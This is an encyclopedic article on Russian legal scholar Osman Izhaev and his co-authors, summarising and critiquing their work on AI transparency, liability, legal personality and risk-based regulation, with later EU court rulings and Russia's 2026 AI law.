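# Osman Izhaev, Russian Legal Scholar of Artificial Intelligence Regulation

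## Career, co-authors and published work

Osman Alikovich Izhaev (Осман Аликович Ижаев) is a Russian legal scholar who writes about how law should govern artificial intelligence. He writes on automated decisions about people, liability for harm caused by AI systems, how to classify those systems by risk, and what AI law Russia should have. He publishes with Dmitry Kuteynikov, a constitutional lawyer, and most of the work also has two senior co-authors, Sergey Zenin and Valerian Lebedev.

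Readers outside Russia are most likely to know Izhaev from *Analysing Risk-Based Approach in the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), an English-language study he wrote with Kuteynikov while the EU's AI law was still being negotiated. Much of his other work is in Russian, but the 2023 paper is a fair introduction to it. It shows the two lawyers reading foreign law closely for use in Russia, which then had policy papers on AI but, by their account, no legislation yet.

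### From the election commission to Tyumen

The record of Izhaev's career consists of the short author notes that Russian journals and publishers print with each work. By 2019 he was a Candidate of Sciences in law (the first Russian research degree, roughly equal to a PhD) and a consultant in the legal department of the Moscow City Election Commission, according to the author note to Kuteynikov, Izhaev and colleagues (2019) in *Lex russica*, a journal of Kutafin Moscow State Law University. He held the same post in June 2020, when the journal published *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (Kuteynikov, Izhaev and colleagues, 2020). He was the only one of its four authors without an academic job.

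By 2022, Izhaev was deputy director of the Institute of Business Law at Kutafin University, according to the title page of the book *Искусственный интеллект и право* ("Artificial Intelligence and Law") and the author note to the journal article *Key approaches to the legal regulation of artificial intelligence*. He wrote both 2022 works with Kuteynikov and other colleagues.

In autumn 2023 Izhaev was a senior researcher at Tyumen State University in western Siberia. He worked under Kuteynikov, who headed a laboratory on social and legal approaches to the use of AI and robotics. The date is fairly exact because the editors of *Legal Issues in the Digital Age* received the two men's manuscript on 14 September and accepted it on 5 October.

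The author notes do not mention his first degree, the subject or date of his dissertation, publications before 2019, work after 2023 or public commentary outside scholarly publishing. Readers can search for more using his ORCID identifier, 0000-0003-3777-8927, or his author number in the Russian index eLibrary, 827391.

### The co-authors and the grant

All the joint works list Kuteynikov first and Izhaev second. Kuteynikov, also a Candidate of Sciences, was a senior lecturer in constitutional and municipal law at Kutafin University in 2020 and an associate professor there in 2022, before the Tyumen post. Zenin, another Candidate of Sciences, directed a research institute at Kutafin in 2020. In 2022 he was a vice-rector of Tyumen State University and director of its Institute of State and Law. Lebedev holds the higher Russian doctorate, Doctor of Sciences. He was a professor of constitutional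 and municipal law at Kutafin throughout this period and by 2022 also held a chair in Tyumen.

In 2023, Izhaev and Kuteynikov worked in a laboratory at the institute that Zenin was directing in 2022. Judging from the dates, this connection probably explains how the two Moscow lawyers came to be in Tyumen.

In 2020 three of the four taught constitutional law and the fourth worked for an election commission, and their choice of subjects reflects this. They usually start with a person whose rights are at stake and an institution that runs the AI system. They write much less about contracts and the ownership of AI technology, which other Russian lawyers were writing about. For example, two of the five other articles in the journal issue with the 2023 paper treat AI as an object of civil law.

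The Russian Foundation for Basic Research, a state fund, paid for most of this work under grant 18-29-16193. The project's title translates as "Theoretical foundations for building legal models of human interaction with cyber-physical, cyber-biological and artificial cognitive systems". A cyber-physical system is one in which software controls something physical, such as a driverless car. A cyber-biological system, roughly, joins computing to a living body, and "artificial cognitive systems" is close to what most people now call AI. An acknowledgement of the grant appears in the 2019 and 2020 articles, the 2022 book and the Tyumen repository's record of *Key approaches*. The book has AI in its title and makes proposals for Russian legislation, which goes beyond the "theoretical foundations" described in the grant.

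The 2023 paper instead received support from a programme of the Higher School of Economics, a Moscow university, that helps authors from Russian research and educational organisations publish in the university's journals.

That 2023 paper also has a note stating that its two authors contributed equally, though it doesn't specify which ideas came from whom. The book has no such note on its title page, and its table of contents doesn't assign chapters to any of its four authors. Views in the four-author works can therefore be attributed only to the group, because nobody outside it can tell which parts were Izhaev's.

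### The questions the works ask

*Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* is about whether a person affected by an algorithm's decision can find out how the algorithm reached it. Kuteynikov and colleagues compare European and American law on this question and then look at where Russia stands. The obstacle is what lawyers and computer scientists call the black box problem, which is that nobody can reliably reconstruct how some algorithms get from the data to the decision. A person who cannot learn the reasons for a decision has little chance of appealing against it.

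Two further works deal with remote biometric identification, the recognition of people at a distance from bodily features such as the face. *Human rights during the mass introduction of artificial intelligence and robotic systems* (2021), by Kuteynikov, Izhaev and colleagues, appeared in English in the Venezuelan journal *Cuestiones Políticas*. It examines how the law can secure human rights once such systems are in wide public use. *Privacy in the realm of Artificial Intelligence Systems Application* (2022), also by Kuteynikov, Izhaev and colleagues, examines what protects private life when cameras can identify passers-by. According to the paper, people in Russia can rely only on the general provisions of the Constitution and of legislation, and those who apply the law mostly protect the interests of the state. If so, a new statute on facial recognition would fix only part of the problem,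 because the same officials and courts would apply it.

In *Key approaches*, Kuteynikov and colleagues compare how the EU, the United States, China and Russia regulate AI, and ask whether Russia's official plan covers the problems it identifies.

The book has the broadest scope, covering the basic legal problems that arise once machines can make decisions by themselves and how Russian law should address them. Kuteynikov and colleagues identify the delegation of decisions to AI systems, the question of who is responsible for the harm these systems cause, and the transparency of their operation. Two specialists in information law, Tatyana Polyakova of the Russian Academy of Sciences and Aleksey Minbaleev of Kutafin University, reviewed the manuscript. Three of the four authors were Minbaleev's colleagues at Kutafin.

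The first chapter begins with the English cotton mills. It describes a state that stayed out of economic life while factory owners worked children for 14 to 16 hours a day, sometimes 18, and that banned workers' unions in 1799. Legal protection came gradually, starting with an 1802 act on the health and morals of apprentices and continuing through a series of factory acts up to 1850. Germany introduced compulsory insurance against sickness, accidents, disability and old age between 1883 and 1889. Kuteynikov and colleagues believe that legislation could have softened most of the social damage of early industrialisation. They similarly hold that the law should not get in the way of useful AI technology, but has to guarantee people's rights while the technology spreads.

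The history is a good argument for social legislation but a weaker one for writing rules in advance. The paper dates the first industrial revolution from 1760, so the first protective statute on its list came some forty years later, in response to abuses that were already obvious. A legislator who wants to regulate AI before the harm is visible has to guess where it will occur, and the factory acts offer little help with that.

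The 2023 paper examines the EU's attempt to write its rules in advance. Kuteynikov and Izhaev ask whether a law can sort AI systems into groups by risk and set duties for each group, and whether the sorting still works for models that can be used for almost anything.

### The basic terms

In the version of the EU text that Kuteynikov and Izhaev worked from, an **AI system** is a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and produces outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, that influence physical or virtual surroundings. The definition is deliberately broad and covers software built by many methods, including neural networks. An earlier version from the European Commission tied the term to a list of programming techniques in an annex. Kuteynikov and Izhaev prefer to define AI by attributes such as the tasks it performs, its autonomy and its capacity to learn.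 They would name particular technologies in technical standards, which are easier to change than a statute.

Russia's 2019 national AI strategy instead defines AI as a set of technological solutions that can imitate human cognitive functions and get results at least comparable with those of the human intellect. The legal scholar Yuri Baturin quotes this definition in the same 2023 issue of *Legal Issues in the Digital Age* and disputes its claim that AI finds solutions outside a preset algorithm. The difference between the Russian and European wording could matter a good deal in practice. A crude program that scores loan applicants would arguably count as an AI system under the European wording because it produces recommendations. Under the Russian wording, it would count only if it matched human intellect at the task, and a program can do people a lot of harm without being that good.

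An **automated decision** is one that an algorithm makes and that has legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as a loan program turning down an applicant without any employee looking at the file. Not all AI systems make such decisions. A translation program, for example, decides nothing about anyone's rights. Software also doesn't have to be an AI system to make them, since even a very simple program can cut off someone's benefits.

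The main European rules on automated decisions are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal consequences for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Other articles require the organisation in charge of the data to provide information about the logic involved. Lawyers disagree about how much information this requires, and the 2020 article discusses that dispute.

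Unlike the GDPR, which starts from the data, the **risk-based approach** places stricter duties on those who build, sell or use an AI system the more that system threatens people's safety or rights. A spam filter and a program that helps decide who gets into university may run on similar technology, but the law can regulate the second far more strictly.

The best-known example of this approach is the EU AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Kuteynikov and Izhaev knew it only as a draft. Work on it began in 2018, the European Commission published the first text in April 2021, and the European Parliament approved an amended version in June 2023. The Parliament, the Commission and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then had to agree on a single text. **The draft Act** therefore refers to several texts, which differed on points as basic as the definition of an AI system.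 All of them sorted systems by risk, from prohibited to low-risk. Kuteynikov and Izhaev expected approval by the end of 2023, but the EU adopted the Act in 2024.

Russia had no such bill, only the 2020 Concept, a plan for regulating AI and robotics until 2024, which the government approved by order No. 2129-r on 19 August 2020. In Russian practice, a "concept" is a policy document that sets out principles and tasks for future legislation but does not bind companies as a statute does. Kuteynikov and Izhaev point out that the Concept declares a risk-based and human-centred approach and that its principles are mostly similar to those of the draft EU Act. Russia's digital ministry did not publish its own bill, a framework law on the use of AI, until 18 March 2026, as the law firm KKMP reported in *The Digital Ministry Has Presented a Bill on Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2026).

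## Machine decisions: delegation, explanation and liability

The 2022 book centres on delegation, transparency and liability, three problems that arise in every field once software can make decisions by itself. Kuteynikov and colleagues wrote about transparency in 2020 and left part of the question open. EU judges have since answered that part, so the 2020 analysis can be checked against their answer.

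### Delegation and legal personality

A legislature could make an AI system a legal person. Companies are legal persons, and so, in some places, are rivers, ships and sacred texts. Humans have legal personality because they are human, but lawmakers invented every other legal person to serve some purpose. A company, for example, limits the risk its founders take. Kuteynikov and colleagues therefore ask whether anyone needs AI systems to have legal personality, and don't think it useful to ask whether a machine resembles a human being closely enough.

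In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most autonomous machines. Experts reporting to the Commission saw no need for it, because a human or a company would bear the liability in the end. The signatories of an open letter objected that company law was no model for machines, since there are always humans behind a company. The draft EU AI Act did not include such a status.

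Copyright is one possible reason to revive the idea, since it is unclear who owns a text that a program wrote. Kuteynikov and colleagues look at two Chinese disputes over reports from 2018. In one, the law firm Feilin sued Baidu over a copied report that the firm had produced with legal search software. The Beijing Internet Court refused to treat the report as a copyrighted work because no human had created it, but said the firm should have some rights in it as the paying user. In the other, Tencent won protection for a stock market report by its Dreamwriter program because its staff had chosen the data, the triggers and the template. Kuteynikov and colleagues conclude that copyright should depend on how much a human contributed and that any rights should go to people or companies, which doesn't require treating a machine as an author. They also think ordinary civil law can determine who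 is liable for harm.

Kuteynikov and colleagues take delegation more seriously. Suppose an AI system manages someone's property and, after studying the market, sells an asset that the owner only meant to rent out. If the law treats the system as a tool, its acts count as the owner's and the sale stands. The researchers expect this to discourage owners from using such systems at all.

They would let an owner register the system as an agent instead, while unregistered systems would remain tools. A state body or a self-regulating organisation would enter the agent in a public register with a list of its powers, similar to a company's charter. Any deal outside those powers would be void, at least during a trial period. The agent would have only a limited, dependent legal personality and would always act for a person, a company or a public body.

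This protects the owner at the buyer's expense, since anyone dealing with an AI agent would have to check the register or risk losing the purchase. Roman law addressed this problem with the *peculium*, a fund that a master let a slave manage and from which the slave's business partners could collect. Kuteynikov and colleagues want to borrow elements of it, but their scheme has no separate fund, so the owner is liable with their own property. In their example, the register would have protected the owner only if the owner had thought to leave selling off the list. It's also not obvious why any of this requires legal personality, since a public register could limit a tool's powers just as well.

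The examples are also commercial, and a void sale is a poor model for a government program that wrongly refuses someone a benefit. The book comes closest to that case in its part on transparency, which describes a 2020 European Commission proposal. The proposal would have let only a human reject a benefits claim, but would have let a program reject a credit card application if a human could review the result afterwards.

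In their final recommendations, Kuteynikov and colleagues say there is no short-term need for a delegation mechanism. The register is therefore a rough proposal for later, and probably shouldn't be treated as more than that.

### The 2020 article on the black box problem

Kuteynikov and colleagues begin the 2020 article with cases in which opaque programs had already done damage. Judges in some US states used software that estimated whether a defendant would reoffend. An independent check found that it gave dark-skinned people risk ratings almost twice as high, and the company behind it would not disclose how it calculated them. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that Google showed ads for well-paid jobs to men six times as often as to women.

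They then turn to the GDPR. Articles 13 and 14 oblige the "controller", the organisation in charge of the data, to tell people about automated decisions, whether it got the data from them or from someone else. Article 15 lets people ask for the same information. This includes "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and likely consequences for them. All three articles refer to Article 22, which covers decisions based *solely* on automated processing.

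Legal scholars have read these words in two ways. The broad reading, which the article attributes to Malgieri and Comandé and to Selbst and Powles, requires the controller to disclose everything about the logic of the decision, including technical information. The narrow reading, which it attributes to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi among others, requires the controller only to describe in advance, and in general terms, how the program decides. Its supporters point out that the GDPR never specifies which information it means.

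In a hypothetical case, Marina applies for a loan, and the bank's program gives her 570 points when she needs 600. On the broad reading, she can find out which data the program used, how much each item counted and how the program combined them. On the narrow reading, the bank tells her before she applies that its software uses income, debts and payment history and that a low score can lead to a refusal, but she learns nothing more after the refusal.

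She may not get even that if a bank employee glances at the score and clicks "confirm", because the bank can then argue that the decision was not *solely* automated. Kuteynikov and colleagues say that people often take part in this token way and that controllers can use it to avoid their duties. The EU's advisory group of data protection authorities rejected this tactic in its guidelines. However, most member states did not adopt the broad reading when they wrote the GDPR into national law, and only a few required detailed information.

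The authors side with the narrow reading of the GDPR's text. Read literally, the regulation doesn't oblige controllers to disclose detailed information about the algorithm. They add that the question remains open and that legal practice will settle it. In the 2022 book, the same four authors instead write that the GDPR is the wrong law for the job and that a separate law, the future EU AI Act, will resolve the problem.

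What would a useful explanation contain? For this, Kuteynikov and colleagues rely on a 2019 study for the European Parliament, which divides transparency into seven areas:

- the data, including its sources and how developers checked it for bias;
- the algorithm itself, including its code and how it works;
- the goals and priorities that the algorithm serves;
- the outcomes of using it;
- compliance, meaning the operator's regular checks and their results;
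- influence, meaning whose interests the algorithm serves;
- usage, meaning which personal data the algorithm uses and how much.

The researchers advise against demanding all of this for a whole system, because it is expensive and still doesn't explain any particular decision. They prefer to explain individual decisions, for example by finding out which variables determined the result. This is the most practical idea in the article, but it fits neither reading of the GDPR very well, because Marina needs more than a notice but doesn't need the code.

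The United States had no general federal law on the subject. Kuteynikov and colleagues describe a patchwork of anti-discrimination statutes that offer incomplete protection against software because Congress wrote them with human decision-makers in mind. One rule is more useful than they acknowledge, because it requires American lenders to give a refused applicant a statement of reasons, which is more than Marina would get under the narrow reading of the GDPR. The article attributes this duty to the Fair Housing Act, while the book attributes it to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

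A 2019 bill in Congress would have made companies assess the impact of their automated decision systems and give a regulator a detailed description of each one. Kuteynikov and colleagues object that it was unclear what "detailed" meant, and that companies could choose whether to publish the results.

In Russia, Article 16 of the 2006 law on personal data bans purely automated decisions with legal consequences, unless the person consents in writing or a federal law allows them. The operator must explain the procedure for making the decision and its possible legal consequences, and must let the person object. Kuteynikov and colleagues' best argument, which doesn't depend on a theory of AI, is that explaining the procedure doesn't give the person the reasons for the decision. Marina would learn that a program decides on loans and that she may object, but she wouldn't learn the reasons she would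 need to contest its decision.

They conclude that Russians should have a right to accessible information explaining the logic of a decision. The operator would have to explain what led to the result, but not necessarily open the black box. They would follow the European model and build this right on personal data law, because that law already applies across all sectors.

This fits poorly with their criticism, a few paragraphs earlier, of the Russian statutory term "automated processing of personal data". They object to it partly because decision systems also analyse data that isn't personal, and they prefer "automated decision-making system". But a right based in personal data law would seem to have the same limit. The official 2020 Concept doesn't fill the gap either, since its cross-sector tasks leave out transparency.

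### The answer from the EU Court of Justice

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The case was *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had turned down a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA gave OQ her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

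If that were right, nobody would have owed OQ an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the lender generally wouldn't have the information to explain its own. The CJEU avoided this result by ruling that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

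This closes much of the loophole that worried Kuteynikov and colleagues, because a bank employee at the end of the process no longer shields the credit agency. Some of the loophole may remain, because the judges considered a situation with three parties. A bank that runs its own scoring program and has an employee confirm the results could still argue that its case is different, and someone would have to show how much the employee relied on the score.

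In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", yet the information it sent her showed very good credit. A Viennese court appointed an expert, who thought CK should get the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and a list of scores for the six months before and after hers.

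The CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because an ordinary person couldn't follow either. However complex the system is, the company must enable the person to understand which of their data it used and how. In a case like CK's, it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

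The ruling didn't fully support either reading in the 2020 article. Kuteynikov and colleagues were right that the GDPR doesn't oblige companies to hand over the full algorithm, but wrong to think that its wording otherwise required so little. The judges relied in part on recital 71, a passage in the GDPR's preamble that mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision", and the 2020 article doesn't discuss it. The right that the judges found in the existing text is very close to the one that Kuteynikov and colleagues wanted Russia to create. Their 2020 guess that practice would settle the matter proved better than their 2022 expectation that new legislation would, since the judges needed only the GDPR.

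Marina could now ask which of her data the bank used and, say, whether she would have got the loan with €2,000 less debt. A bank can often answer the second question by changing one figure and running the program again, even if nobody understands how the model works. So the black box is less of an obstacle to an appeal than the 2020 article suggests. But Marina wouldn't learn whether it was reasonable to count her debts so heavily, and she would have to trust the bank's account of its own program.

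A company that claims trade secrecy must now show the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests. The CJEU ruled against an Austrian provision that generally denied people access when it would compromise a trade secret.

### Reception among Russian scholars

Artur Mochalov, a constitutional lawyer at Ural State Law University, uses the 2020 article most visibly. In *Transparency of algorithms as a legal principle of automated processing of data*, he cites it for the two readings of the GDPR and criticizes both. He argues that full disclosure could expose a developer's trade secrets, would tell most people nothing, and may be impossible for a company that only licensed the software. A general description lets the company choose what to reveal. He warns that either kind of disclosure can become a formality. The CJEU later ruled, for much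 the same reason, that disclosing a formula alone is not enough.

Mochalov also criticizes Article 16 for covering the procedure and not the logic, and he points out another gap. Read literally, the article doesn't apply when a program only builds a profile of a loan applicant and a bank employee then decides. The situation in SCHUFA was similar, and Russian law had no equivalent of the European ruling in that case.

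He also looked at what happened when Russia did require disclosure. Since 2023, websites that recommend content or goods have had to publish how their recommendation systems work. The online shop Ozon told its customers that it uses "gradient boosting of decision trees". The law did not require the description to be understandable, which is why the word "accessible" in the 2020 conclusion matters.

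Yuliya Kharitonova of Moscow State University lists the 2020 article among her sources in *Legal Means of Providing the Principle of Transparency of the Artificial Intelligence* (2023), but favors other remedies. She considers full disclosure of code or model architecture impossible and unjustified. She proposes compulsory audits, certification of AI models, and a right to refuse automated processing or object to its results. She also wants transparency to extend beyond personal data, which would avoid the awkward limit in the 2020 proposal. Mochalov replies that Kharitonova confuses transparency with control, and that an audit shouldn't replace an explanation to the person concerned. He seems right, at least for someone like Marina, who wants to know about her own loan even if an auditor finds that the program is fair on average.

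Elvira Talapina of the Institute of State and Law takes a similar position in *Transparency of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2025), where she sums up the newer duty to inform consumers as "know + understand". Her reference list includes nothing by Izhaev or his co-authors, so the similarity is not evidence of influence.

### Liability for harm

Kuteynikov and colleagues cite the more than 16,000 deaths on Russian roads in 2020 to show why driverless vehicles are attractive. They accept that AI systems will still sometimes hurt people, and they compare three ways to decide who pays.

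Fault-based liability makes whoever acted intentionally or carelessly pay. It is flexible and suits the industry, but the victim has to identify the culprit. The authors imagine a company that lets a self-learning AI system run a dam, using sensors for temperature, humidity and water level. One night the system opens the emergency gates and floods thousands of homes. The cause could be a software error, bad training, defective sensors, an unforeseen combination of inputs or outside interference, and investigators would find it almost impossible to tell which. Kuteynikov and colleagues reject the fault model for this reason. (The sentence that rejects it says "no-fault" liability, evidently a slip, since they go on to defend no-fault liability.)

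Under what they call subsidiary liability, one party answers for another, as parents do for children or employers for employees. The AI system would need its own assets, and the person it worked for would cover any shortfall. They set this option aside partly because they think it suits general AI, which they did not expect in the short or medium term. That reason is weaker now, since a year later Kuteynikov and Izhaev were writing about models that can be used for almost anything. Their stronger objection is that the further a system strays from its assigned task, the harder it is to say that it was acting for anyone.

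That leaves strict liability, under which the law sets in advance who is liable, regardless of fault. Article 1079 of the Russian Civil Code already makes the owner of a "source of increased danger" pay for the harm it causes, unless that harm came from force majeure or the victim's own intent. Article 1095 makes the seller or manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product. In the dam case, the homeowners could claim from the company that owns the system.

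Kuteynikov and colleagues prefer this model but think it unfair to owners, who may do little more than tell a car where to go. They adopt a principle from an expert report for the European Commission that the party with the most control over the system should be strictly liable. This would usually be the operator who maintains the software and data, not the owner.

The amendment is fairer to owners, but it loses much of what made strict liability attractive. The flooded homeowners would again have to look inside a complicated business to find out who controlled the system most, and the owner and the operator would each have a reason to blame the other. A draft programme for a driverless-car trial, which the authors cite as a first step towards more flexible rules, has a similar problem. The operator would be responsible for failures in routing and dispatch, and the company's chief executive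 or its technical staff for faults in the vehicle, so someone would first have to establish what went wrong. It would be simpler to let victims claim from the owner and leave the owner to recover the money from the operator, an option the authors don't consider.

They also move rather quickly from dangerous machines to AI systems in general. The definition they quote for a source of increased danger covers material objects, such as mechanisms and cars, and their own examples are driverless vehicles, drones and surgical robots. A loan-scoring program is hard to fit into that list. If it wrongly refuses Marina, she would probably have to rely on the rules about defective products and services. The authors concede that finding a defect in an AI system after the event can be extremely difficult, so an explanation of the refusal might be her only evidence.

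## Which regulatory model Russia should choose

Russia could have added rules on explanations and liability to its existing statutes, or written a general AI law as the EU was doing. Kuteynikov and colleagues compare the foreign models in their 2022 article and make proposals for Russia in the book of the same year. They admit that human rights and innovation sometimes conflict.

### The argument from industrialisation

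In the book, Kuteynikov and colleagues base their case for legislating at all on the history of the English factory acts. The 1802 act limited the working hours of child apprentices and required employers to give them clothing and safety instruction.

Persuaded by the historian R. M. Hartwell's evidence, they conclude that most workers' real incomes grew between 1800 and 1850. But they complain that people who already had capital took most of the gains, and that living standards rose in spite of state policy. The analogy works best on this point, because AI could also make a country richer while harming some people who gain little from it, such as loan applicants whom a program wrongly refuses.

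It explains less well why the law came late. The authors blame laissez-faire, the belief that the state should stay out of the economy. They treat even the 1799 ban on unions as an application of it, though the ban was a large intervention in the labour market on the employers' side. Another of their examples instead shows the danger of old laws. The Act of Settlement of 1662 let parishes send newcomers away, so factory owners who hired workers from elsewhere had to break it until, by the authors' account, a 1795 act repealed it.

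In 1876, a machinist in Munich earned about 270 marks a year and a lawyer in private practice about 34,000. German union membership rose from some 25,000 in 1875 to 47,000 by 1877–1878. Chancellor Otto von Bismarck feared a revolution, and the insurance laws of 1883 to 1889 followed. Workers got their insurance partly because they had organised. Marina, the loan applicant from the 2020 article, doesn't know whom else the bank's program has refused, and people in her position are unlikely to frighten a government. Legislators therefore have a reason not to wait for public pressure, but they still have to work out which rules to write.

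### The American and Chinese models

The United States had no general AI law. Kuteynikov and colleagues regard this as a deliberate policy of dealing with problems as they come up. They count 50 bills mentioning AI in the Congress of 2017–2018 and 175 in the Congress of 2019–2020, and say that only seven became law, which is 4% if they mean the 175 later bills and 3% if they mean all 225. The seven acts dealt with largely unrelated matters, such as the budget, research centres and defence. Congress still had many separate AI bills before it in August 2026, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026).

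Federal agencies do most of the regulating. In November 2020 the White House told them to avoid new rules, or to use pilot programmes and voluntary standards instead, if existing law was enough or new legislation was out of proportion to the expected economic benefit. The most important agency for AI is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. It applies a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices and statutes on credit reports and equal access to credit.

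Kuteynikov and colleagues' best example is Everalbum, a photo storage company. In 2018 it told users that it would apply facial recognition to their pictures only if they agreed. The FTC alleged that facial recognition was on by default for almost all accounts until April 2019, and that the company had used faces from users' photos to develop a recognition service for business clients. Under the settlement, which the FTC reached without any AI statute, Everalbum had to delete the biometric data of people who hadn't consented and any recognition models it had built with users' photos. The authors expect the case to become a guide for the whole industry, since it shows that a company can lose a model trained on improperly obtained data.

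They like the low cost of entering the American market, but they worry that many people could be harmed before agencies and courts work out how to prevent it.

China's 2017 national plan aims to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Kuteynikov and colleagues say that central direction brings new technology into public use much faster there than in the EU or the US, citing driverless cars in marked zones and automated internet courts. Private companies and local authorities do most of the work. But in Kuteynikov and colleagues' view, the state can also intervene almost without limit in private companies, and it uses the same innovations to build a single system of control over all areas of social life. They think privacy in China depends more on decisions by the authorities than on independent courts, even though the country has data protection laws.

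The article does not recommend a model. In the book, Kuteynikov and colleagues choose the EU's risk-based approach, although they fear that too many requirements could slow the industry down.

### What the 2020 Concept left out

The 2020 Concept was the closest Russia had to its own regulatory model. It names the legal problems that AI raises in every field, including liability for harm, ownership of what AI produces, the "delegation" of decisions to AI, and the difficulty of fully explaining decisions based on probabilities. It sets a dozen general tasks for lawmakers, such as improving access to data and developing insurance. It also lists the sectors whose legislation needs changes, among them health care, transport and finance.

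Kuteynikov and colleagues approve of the sectoral part, because a rule for surgical robots may not suit a bank. They mainly object that the general tasks don't match the problems. No task deals with the transparency and accountability of algorithms or settles what AI law should cover. Other tasks, such as easing exports, don't correspond to any listed problem. They also find the term "delegation" unclear, and want the black box problem solved before the law lets AI systems make binding decisions.

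The criticism is fair because officials who work through a list of tasks can easily forget a problem that isn't on it. On a generous reading, though, the task on legally significant decisions could cover some transparency rules.

Kuteynikov and colleagues are less convincing about identification, meaning that people should know when they are dealing with an AI system. They say this isn't a fundamental problem because it is enough to inform people. The related question of labelling AI-generated content proved harder to settle. In June 2026, www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) reported that mandatory labels had disappeared from the Russian AI bill, and that developers and platforms would only have to let users add them. A few weeks later, CNews's *How Russia Will Regulate Artificial Intelligence to Support Spiritual and Moral Values* (2026) said the adopted law introduces labelling on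 social networks.

### The book's proposals

Kuteynikov and colleagues divide their proposals into urgent ones and ones for a new policy after 2025.

The most urgent issue is remote biometric identification. Human rights groups had counted 13 Russian regions with facial recognition cameras, and the authors say that the courts always sided with the state when people challenged the cameras. The authors propose a temporary ban on such identification until lawmakers have written proper rules and discussed them widely with the public. The rules would list the situations and places in which the authorities may identify people, and say how to inform passers-by. They would also forbid identifying people by discriminatory traits or transferring the data to other countries, and would require regular audits and the eventual destruction of the data.

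The second urgent proposal is to outlaw social rating, whether nationwide, in one region or in one area of life. Nobody in government had announced such a system, but the authors worried that the state was merging its databases and biometric systems into "superservices" that could support one.

The third would create a legal category of anonymous data, as in the EU, so that companies could train AI systems on properly anonymised records without following the rules for personal data. This is useful, but it mostly helps the industry, so it looks out of place in a group that the authors define by high risks to human rights.

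The book makes five more proposals for the period after 2025. Two are the liability rule based on control and the register of AI agents. Another is to define AI systems by their ability to learn and act autonomously, and to leave the list of programming methods to a register that officials or an industry body can update. The authors would also classify AI systems by risk, using more criteria than the European Commission did. Besides the danger to human rights, the assessment would consider a system's technical features, autonomy and context of use. The authors expect this to help companies work out which risk group a product belongs to, but the extra criteria could just as easily make that harder, since companies would have more points to dispute.

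The last proposal is a set of transparency rules. Each AI system would keep an automatic log of its operation, and the public would learn its developer, purpose, limits and results in official checks. Developers would have to make their systems reliable and safe and check that their training data is objective and representative. They could not use data that includes sex, age, ethnicity, religion or political views. Audits would be both internal and external, with a state body in charge of the external ones.

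The ban on such data is probably a mistake. A program can often infer a person's sex or ethnicity from other details, and an auditor who doesn't know which applicants are women can't easily check whether the program treats them worse. A medical system that ignores age and sex could also be less accurate.

Oddly, the transparency proposal also doesn't repeat the right to an explanation from the 2020 article, so Marina could read about the bank's program in general and still not learn why it refused her. It is also odd that the authors put transparency in their less urgent group, since their main criticism of the government's Concept is that it neglects transparency.

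### The law of 2026

The framework bill that the digital ministry published in March 2026 changed a great deal before it became law. The original had a title about the principles of state regulation rather than support for the technology, and the presidential council on civil legislation criticised it, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The original covered the whole AI market. The adopted version focuses on large foundation models, as Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* explains. Foundation models, such as those behind chatbots, are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks.

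The State Duma passed the bill in all three readings within two days, finishing on 8 July. The president signed it, and the official text appeared on 26 July. CNews reported that most of it would apply from 1 September 2026 and the rest from 1 March 2027. Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, count just 13 articles in the law and note that it defines AI in general but ties the main duties to large models.

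The law defines a large model as one that has at least a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and performs many intellectual tasks at a human level, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). Kuteynikov and colleagues had advised against overloading statutes with technical detail, and fixed numbers like this one become outdated quickly. The law's general definition of AI mentions self-learning, as they wanted, but it closely follows the 2019 national strategy.

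The threshold matters more for the systems it excludes than for those it covers. A program that scores loan applicants does one job and probably has far fewer than a billion parameters, so the main duties in the new law don't apply to Marina's bank. They probably don't apply to most facial recognition cameras either. The Moskva news agency reported in *State Duma Approves Bill on Supporting AI Development* (2026) that other federal laws or presidential acts may set special rules for large models in policing, public order and defence.

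The law also creates two categories of model, based on where their components come from rather than on risk. According to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Putin Has Signed a Framework Law on Regulating AI* (2026), "sovereign" models may contain only Russian components, while "national" ones may include open foreign components. Both must comply with Russian law and with "traditional spiritual and moral values". A developer who wants either status must have the model checked for this, according to *Russia's State Duma Has Adopted a Law on AI* (2026) on the community news site Linux.org.ru. The check isn't designed to test whether a model treats people fairly, and a fully Russian model can wrongly refuse someone a benefit as easily as a foreign one.

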